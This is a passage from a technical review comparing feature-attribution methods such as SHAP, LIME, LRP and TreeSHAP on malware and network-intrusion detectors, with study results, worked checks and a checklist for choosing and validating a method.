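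Attributions from a single method can also depend on how features are represented. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that dividing a numerical feature, such as age, into bins shifted SHAP attributions by more than Kernel SHAP's sampling error, even though the predictions were almost the same. For LIME, the shift was mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs. It was larger in one condition, but LIME's median R², a measure of fit, was between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition and so did not reveal the difference. The paper recommends publishing a noise floor, which is the amount that attributions vary when only the random seed changes.

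Retraining raises a similar difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one detector relies on packing and another, equally accurate, relies on the start-up key. Faithful rankings would order the two features differently for each detector, but stability requires the same order for both. Giving up completeness and reporting a tie avoids the conflict. The proof is four lines long, and its authors checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

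People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so an auditor should not rely on attributions alone when a model's owner has something to hide.

### Checks for a real detector

It is useful to test an attribution method on a model whose relevant features are already known. *Regional Explanations* uses a model that returns x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most zero and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. All the features are independent and lie between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, x₃ has no effect unless x₆ changes too. But SHAP also scores coalitions of features that leave out x₆, and for these it averages over both formulas. As a result, the attribution for x₁ is three-quarters of its value, and the attribution for x₃ is a quarter of its value. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.9, the attributions are 0.15 and 0.225, so SHAP ranks the inactive feature higher.

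The paper reports that 41 per cent of SHAP's top features were the active ones, compared with 53 per cent for LIME and 97 per cent for the paper's own method, R-LOCO. R-LOCO groups similar inputs and measures importance within each group. The SHAP figure seems too low, because with the fractions above, exact SHAP values would identify the active features about 80 per cent of the time if x₆ is not a candidate for the top features. Details of the estimation or scoring probably explain part of the gap.

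An analyst can run a similar test by replacing the detector with a short formula, such as the one for the invented detector, while keeping the real background files and the same software settings. If the software's attributions differ from those worked out by hand, the settings or the number of samples is wrong. If they match, the software computes SHAP values correctly, but those values may still not answer the analyst's question. The randomisation tests used on LRP are weaker because they show only whether the attributions respond to the model's weights.

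Another check is to repeat the explanation with a second background sample of different composition. This can expose cancellation, because opposite effects rarely cancel exactly in both samples. In the regression tree, x₁ has a SHAP value of zero when x₂ is 1 in half of the background data. The value is +0.125 if x₂ is 1 in a quarter of the data and −0.125 if x₂ is 1 in three-quarters. A feature whose attribution changes sign like this clearly affects the model's output.

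The most direct check is to edit the input and run the model again. For the tree's input (1,1), changing x₂ leaves the output at 1, changing x₁ raises it to 1.5, and changing both lowers it to −0.5. Changing x₁ therefore affects the output by itself, while changing x₂ affects it only if x₁ also changes. Deletion tests apply the same check to the features that an explanation ranks highest.

With the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, editing each feature once takes 2,568 queries, but editing every pair takes about 3.3 million. A practical compromise is to edit the 20 highest-ranked features singly and in pairs, which takes 210 queries, and then a random selection of features with attributions near zero, since cancellation could have hidden their effects. Where possible, the analyst should change the program itself and extract its features again, because changing one feature value directly can produce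 a combination that no real file could have.

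## Explaining malware and intrusion detectors

Researchers have applied feature attributions to detectors of Windows and Android malware, malicious PDF files, phishing, network intrusions and vulnerable source code, mostly to help analysts sort alerts, to find flaws in the training data or to debug the detector. To test a feature, an analyst has to change the program and extract its features again. This takes time, so a security team needs an explanation method that picks the right features to test.

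Sorting alerts is the detection task closest to an analyst's daily work. Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia monitors its network with Suricata, which raises an alert when traffic matches a known attack signature. Few of these alerts matter. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues trained a neural network on alerts that people had labeled important or irrelevant, then explained its classifications. For one important alert, LIME gave a positive weight to the rarity of its signature among similar alerts.

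Flaws in training data are often artefacts, patterns that separate the classes but have nothing to do with the task. Warnecke and colleagues explained a network that detects malicious PDF files. Its most important features included the number of JavaScript elements, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript. But the network also relied on the number of trailer sections and of boxes the size of US letter paper. The JavaScript features were also a weakness. JavaScript appeared in 88 per cent of the malicious files and 6 per cent of the benign ones, so an attacker might avoid detection by hiding it or doing without it.

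Feature attributions can help debug a detector. As an example, *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) cites Drichel and Meyer's 2023 work on botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Some botnets contact their operators through algorithmically generated domain names, which neural networks can learn to recognise. Drichel and Meyer used gradient-based attributions to find biases in these classifiers. Removing the biases made the classifiers perform worse, which suggests that the biases had inflated their earlier results.

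### Six methods on four detectors

Later studies take many of their criteria from Warnecke and colleagues, who rebuilt four published detectors:

| Detector | What it looks for | Type of network | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware, from permissions, code features and network addresses | Fully connected | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDFs, from 135 properties | Fully connected | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
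| DAMD | Android malware, from raw program instructions | Convolutional | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code, in snippets of 50 tokens | Recurrent | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

They explained the predictions with LRP (using the epsilon rule), Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models using only queries to the classifier. They left out DeepLIFT because it is closely related to Integrated Gradients.

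Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods by six criteria. For descriptive accuracy, they used a deletion test, removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the predicted class's score falls. Sparsity is high if most features get attributions near zero, which leaves an analyst few to read. Stability is the overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same input, and efficiency is the time needed per explanation. A method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every input, and robust if an attacker cannot manipulate the explanation independently of the prediction.

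The averages over the four detectors were:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 176 |
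| Kernel SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The time for LRP is the average of the paper's four figures. The paper's summary gives 0.05 seconds, which is the sum of the four. The times for LIME, LEMNA and Kernel SHAP exclude the time spent creating and classifying altered copies, so the real gap is larger.

Results varied widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal substantially lowered the detector's confidence. Their deletion scores were about 0.50, while Kernel SHAP's was 0.97, meaning the detector stayed almost as confident without the instructions that Kernel SHAP ranked highest. On VulDeePecker, however, LIME's score of 0.57 was the same as Integrated Gradients' and better than LRP's 0.63.

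Whether an analyst can use an explanation can depend on its sparsity. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, 14 instructions had an attribution above a fifth of the maximum under LRP, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA.

Warnecke and colleagues rated every method as weak on robustness because other researchers had published attacks on each of them or on similar methods. They did not run their own robustness tests. The published attacks mostly concern images, where tiny changes go unnoticed, whereas an attacker who changes a program's instructions can easily break it.

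They recommend LRP or Integrated Gradients when the model's weights are available and LIME when they are not. They also trained a substitute network on the original model's predictions and explained the substitute with LRP. About 70 per cent of the top ten features matched the original's for Drebin+, and about 55 per cent for Mimicus+. This approach needs very many queries, but the substitutes' explanations were closer to the original's LRP explanations than those of the query-only methods.

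The query-only methods might have done better with more samples. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies per explanation, which is fewer than four per feature for Mimicus+ and far fewer than one per feature for DAMD, whose inputs contain up to 520,000 instructions. No regression can reliably estimate that many weights from 500 copies. On DAMD, the overlap between runs was 0.04 for LIME and 0.007 for Kernel SHAP. The comparison is good evidence only of how these methods perform with few samples.

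### Empty explanations for harmless apps

For some inputs, the query-only methods gave no explanation. In one example, Kernel SHAP assigned zero to every feature of an Android app, while plain gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the app launcher and the internet permission. The paper describes this app as benign in the text but as malware in a caption.

Warnecke and colleagues attribute the problem to an imbalance between the classes. A few features can make an app look malicious, while many make it look harmless. Switching off random features therefore soon makes a malicious app look benign but hardly ever makes a benign app look malicious. If every altered copy of an app gets the same label, the regression has no differences in label to fit.

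They found that a usable explanation sometimes needed only 5 per cent of the copies to fall into the other class. Only 24 per cent of the benign inputs for Drebin+ and 6 per cent of those for DAMD reached that level, compared with about 95 per cent or more of the malicious ones. Across all four detectors, about a third of the inputs did not reach it. These figures come from a table in the paper, and its text gives slightly different ones.

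The setup contributed to this problem. Suppose a file writes a start-up key and has a signature, but is not packed. The invented detector gives it a score of −1, which triggers no alert, and no copy with features switched off triggers one either. With the all-zero reference, the attributions for the verdict are therefore (0, 0, 0). For the log-odds they are (0, 0, −1), which shows that the signature lowered the score. Explaining the score instead of the class label avoids many empty explanations. Using malicious background files also helps, because the attributions then explain why the file looks safer than malware.

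### What the explanations revealed

Warnecke and colleagues report artefacts in all four datasets. Drebin+ treated the combination of a touchscreen, the app launcher and the internet permission as a sign of a harmless app, although these features are common in malware too. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had overfitted to quirks of its training data. It also truncates code after 50 tokens, which can remove the lines an analyst needs to judge the vulnerability.

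Other explanations matched what the malware does. For malicious apps, Drebin+ relied on permissions to send text messages and read the phone's state. This fits the FakeInstaller family, which makes money by secretly texting premium-rate numbers. In GoldDream apps, LRP and Integrated Gradients highlighted the same sequence of instructions every time. This sequence belongs to a function that intercepts text messages and calls and stores their details, which the malware then sends to a server.

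Developers can find artefacts without precise attributions. They only have to notice that an implausible feature repeatedly ranks near the top, and can then retrain the detector without it. Sorting alerts requires more precision because the analyst depends on the explanation of a single prediction.

### What a deletion test measures

Warnecke and colleagues deleted features from Drebin+ and Mimicus+ by setting them to zero. They replaced DAMD's features with an instruction that does nothing and VulDeePecker's with a row of zeros. Tests like these favour explanations that also treat zero as neutral.

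Suppose a file is packed but has no start-up key and no signature, so the invented detector gives it a score of 1. Compared with a signed, unpacked file, which scores −1, packing and the missing signature each contribute 1 point. Removing the packing would lower the score to 0, and so would adding a signature. A test that sets features to zero detects only the effect of packing, because the signature feature is already zero, so it makes the signature half of the explanation seem worthless.

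Kernel SHAP's poor results are more likely due to sampling error than to this bias, since only 28 per cent of its top features stayed the same between runs. Warnecke and colleagues report that LIME and Kernel SHAP also switched features off by setting them to zero, as the test did, so the bias probably does not explain the result. The bias would matter more for SHAP values computed against a background of ordinary benign files.

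Zeroing features can also create files unlike any in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) describes a version of the test that avoids such files by retraining and retesting the detector without the top features. But this version measures whether other features can replace the ones removed.

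In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) found that XGBoost's built-in importance measure for an intrusion detector was heavily concentrated on a single feature, called Number. When Tolay retrained the detector without Number, the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attacks caught, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557. Other features evidently carry the same information, so the original detector may still have relied on Number.

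A deletion test is easier to interpret if it replaces features with values from the same reference or background data that the explanation used. It should also delete randomly chosen features for comparison, because deleting many features changes most scores no matter how they were chosen.

### From Kernel SHAP to TreeSHAP

Warnecke and colleagues could not test TreeSHAP because all four detectors were neural networks, and their Kernel SHAP results are weak evidence of how it would perform. TreeSHAP has no noise from sampling coalitions, and because it normally explains the log-odds, it doesn't need altered copies of the input to change class. Its deletion score on comparable malware detectors is still unknown. Correlated features and the choice of background are problems for both versions of SHAP.

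Tolay measured TreeSHAP's speed on CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from Internet of Things devices such as cameras and smart plugs. More than half of its valid records were exact duplicates, which Tolay removed so that the same record could not appear in both the training and test data. The results on test data with equal numbers of attacks and benign records were:

| Detector | F1 | Benign records flagged | Seconds to explain 5,000 records | Top-five similarity after small changes |
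|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 0.97% | 5.6 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 0.23% | 700.8 | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.46% | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The random forest raised the fewest false alarms, but TreeSHAP took 476 times as long to explain it as to explain XGBoost. The forest had half as many trees, but they could be 20 levels deep instead of 8, and TreeSHAP's running time rises steeply with depth. Each time is a single measurement on an ordinary computer, and a small network device could be much slower.

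For the last column, Tolay slightly changed some traffic statistics without changing the predicted class. The figure is the number of features in the top five both before and after the change, divided by the number in the top five at either point. The differences come from how the detector responds to these changes. A tree's output can jump when a value crosses a split, and some change in the explanation is then correct.

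In the balanced test, explaining only the alerts cut the work by about half but left every missed attack unexplained. Tolay therefore also explained records that XGBoost had classified as benign but given an attack probability above 0.65 per cent. This covered 95 per cent of the missed attacks and still saved 23 per cent of the work. These figures imply that the rule explained about 53 per cent of the benign records, so it would save less than half of the work even on a network with almost no attacks.

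### Two comparisons on neural networks

Two 2025 studies that compared explanations of neural networks for intrusion detection use different names for the same tool, the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which implements Deep SHAP. Arreche and Abdallah call it DeepLIFT, while Kalakoti and colleagues call it SHAP and use Captum's version of DeepLIFT as a separate method.

Arreche and Abdallah compared Deep SHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients on three public datasets with between 29 and 78 features. No method won consistently. In one test, they varied the two highest-ranked features of 100 records per class and counted how often the predicted class changed. For port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections, the class changed for these shares of records:

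| Dataset | Deep SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CICIDS-2017 | 98% | 31% | 0% |

The test is strict because a record far from the decision boundary may keep its class even if the explanation is right. Still, such a complete reversal means a ranking of methods on one dataset does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

The differences in speed were clearer. For 10,000 records from CICIDS-2017, LRP took 0.9 seconds, Integrated Gradients 0.4 seconds and Deep SHAP 22 minutes. Deep SHAP's time per record rose from 0.017 seconds in a batch of 500 to 0.13 seconds in a batch of 10,000. This could happen if the background data grew with the batch, in which case fixing its size would reduce the time.

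Arreche and Abdallah conclude that methods with access to the network's weights match or beat LIME and SHAP on every criterion except stability. This conclusion is weak because the results for LIME and SHAP come from their earlier study, which also covered random forests, support vector machines and other models, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between methods. The stability exception does not contradict Warnecke and colleagues, because explanations of single records were identical in every run and only the rankings over whole datasets varied. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods in production yet, partly because an attacker could replace the detector with one that produces misleading explanations.

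Kalakoti and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network, which classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. They evaluated explanations for 2,000 alerts:

| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Analysts' five features found in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.421 | 0.362 | 53% |
| Deep SHAP | 0.396 | 0.025 | 47% |
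| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 0.177 | 34% |

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced random sets of features with baseline values and correlated the change in the output with the sum of those features' attributions. Like other deletion tests, this can favour a method whose reference matches the baseline. That may be why DeepLIFT did so much better than Deep SHAP, which uses nearly the same algorithm with a different reference. But Integrated Gradients often uses the same all-zero reference as DeepLIFT and came last, so the reference cannot be the whole explanation. Unless the researchers rebuilt PyTorch's LSTM layer for Captum, DeepLIFT's scores also partly reflect ordinary gradients.

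Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score in Warnecke and colleagues' study but the worst faithfulness here. To find the best method for its detector, a team therefore has to test the candidates on that detector.

### Short lists with a guarantee

An analyst reading a list of attributions must decide how many features to consider. Logic-based methods avoid this decision by returning a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the alert, the same idea that defines logical relevance. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared TreeSHAP with one such method, VoTE-XAI. VoTE-XAI starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the alert would no longer be guaranteed without it.

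They trained XGBoost detectors on three datasets of attacks on 5G mobile networks and explained 268 correct alerts:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Features with a positive SHAP value | Features in one minimal set | TreeSHAP, seconds per alert | VoTE-XAI, seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 | 0.0017 |
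| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

(The times come from a larger sample of 3,600 alerts.)

The comparison of lengths is unfair to SHAP because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, however small, to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. In practice, an analyst would probably read only the top five or ten. An analyst cannot safely shorten MSA's long list of 27 to 41 features, because shortening a minimal set removes its guarantee.

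The speed advantage may also be smaller than it looks. TreeSHAP took 0.003 seconds to explain a single prediction from Tolay's XGBoost detector and 0.0003 seconds per record in a large batch, even though the detector had three times as many trees as the model in the 5G study. The hardware and tree depths differed, but fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the 0.03 seconds in the 5G study.

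An alert can have hundreds of minimal sets, and VoTE-XAI returns one of them unless the user asks for all. Finding them all took between 0.5 and 9 seconds per alert for 5G-NIDD, but about 17 hours for a single type of attack in MSA. Seventeen hours is too long when responding to an attack, though it may be acceptable in an investigation afterwards.

The two methods often disagreed about which features mattered. For one type of port scan, the total number of bytes and a value that reflects the distance to the target each appeared in more than 90 per cent of the minimal sets, yet both had an average SHAP value of about zero. All of SHAP's top features also appeared in minimal sets. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that SHAP can miss evidence that matters for security, and note that some of the features it missed are known signs of attack. However, the guarantee covers every combination of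 values, including traffic that could never occur, so a feature may be in a minimal set only because it rules out impossible records.

They also report that SHAP values varied more than VoTE-XAI's minimal sets among alerts of the same attack type. They measured variation by the range of values for SHAP and by how often a feature appeared for VoTE-XAI, so the results are not directly comparable. Two attacks of the same type can also trigger alerts for different reasons, in which case accurate explanations should differ.

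The most useful result for sorting alerts is that explanations for the 37 false alarms in 5G-NIDD mostly featured the size and shape of the traffic. Explanations for real attacks also included features such as connection handshake timing or the route through the network. An analyst might give lower priority to alerts whose explanations lack such features, but Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani did not test this rule on new alerts.

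### Whether analysts decide better

None of these studies measured whether explanations improve an analyst's decisions. Kalakoti and colleagues asked the university's analysts which five features they considered most important and compared the answers with the attributions. Agreement shows only that an explanation looks sensible, because a detector can use features that no analyst would choose, and a faithful explanation must then disagree with the analysts. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani leave user studies to future work.

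Better evidence comes from fraud detection, where analysts also review alerts one at a time. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts real transactions with the data alone, with the model's score added, or with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for decision trees. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding any of the three kinds of explanation recovered only part of that loss.

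In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. The apparent benefit in the first study therefore depended on how the researchers set up the task. Neither experiment involved malware or network alerts, but their results give little reason to assume that attributions make analysts more accurate.

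Trust and preference are separate outcomes. Analysts in the first fraud study liked LIME least, but their preference does not show which method led to the best decisions. Higher trust is not always better. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanations were useful because they made people trust a bad classifier less.

A security team could run a similar trial with old alerts whose true causes it knows. It would randomly assign each alert to one of the three levels of information and record the analysts' errors and the time they took. The sample should include enough of the detector's mistakes to show whether explanations help analysts notice those mistakes or just make analysts more likely to agree with the detector.

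### Choosing a method

The type of detector and the team's access to it rule out most of the options:

| Detector and access | First choice | When time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, with the model file | Interventional TreeSHAP | Path-dependent TreeSHAP, run in batches |
| Neural network, with its weights | Deep SHAP, or DeepLIFT with a few references | LRP with the epsilon rule |
| Queries only, up to a few hundred features | Permutation SHAP | LIME with several random seeds |
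| Queries only, thousands of features | Permutation SHAP on groups of related features | LIME on the same groups, with several random seeds |

The choice for neural networks differs from Warnecke and colleagues' advice because LRP does not let the analyst choose what to compare a file with. If that comparison doesn't matter, LRP is simpler. For tree detectors, a logic-based method is worth adding when the analyst needs to know which values guarantee the alert.

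A team can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question. To explain why a file triggered an alert, use benign files of the same type as the background. To explain why a file did not trigger one, use malicious files. In both cases, explain the log-odds unless the question is about the verdict itself.
2. Time the method on 100 recent alerts, using the hardware that will run it. If it is too slow, explain only the alerts, reduce the background data or train a detector with shallower trees.
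3. For methods that use sampling, repeat the explanations with different seeds. If the top features change, increase the number of samples or group the features.
4. Run a deletion test on the same 100 alerts, with replacement values from the background data. Compare the method with at least one alternative and with random deletion, and reject it if it does no better than random.
5. Before acting on a single explanation, change the features it ranks highest, one at a time and in pairs, and run the detector again. If the score does not respond as expected, rely on the detector's new scores instead of the attributions.
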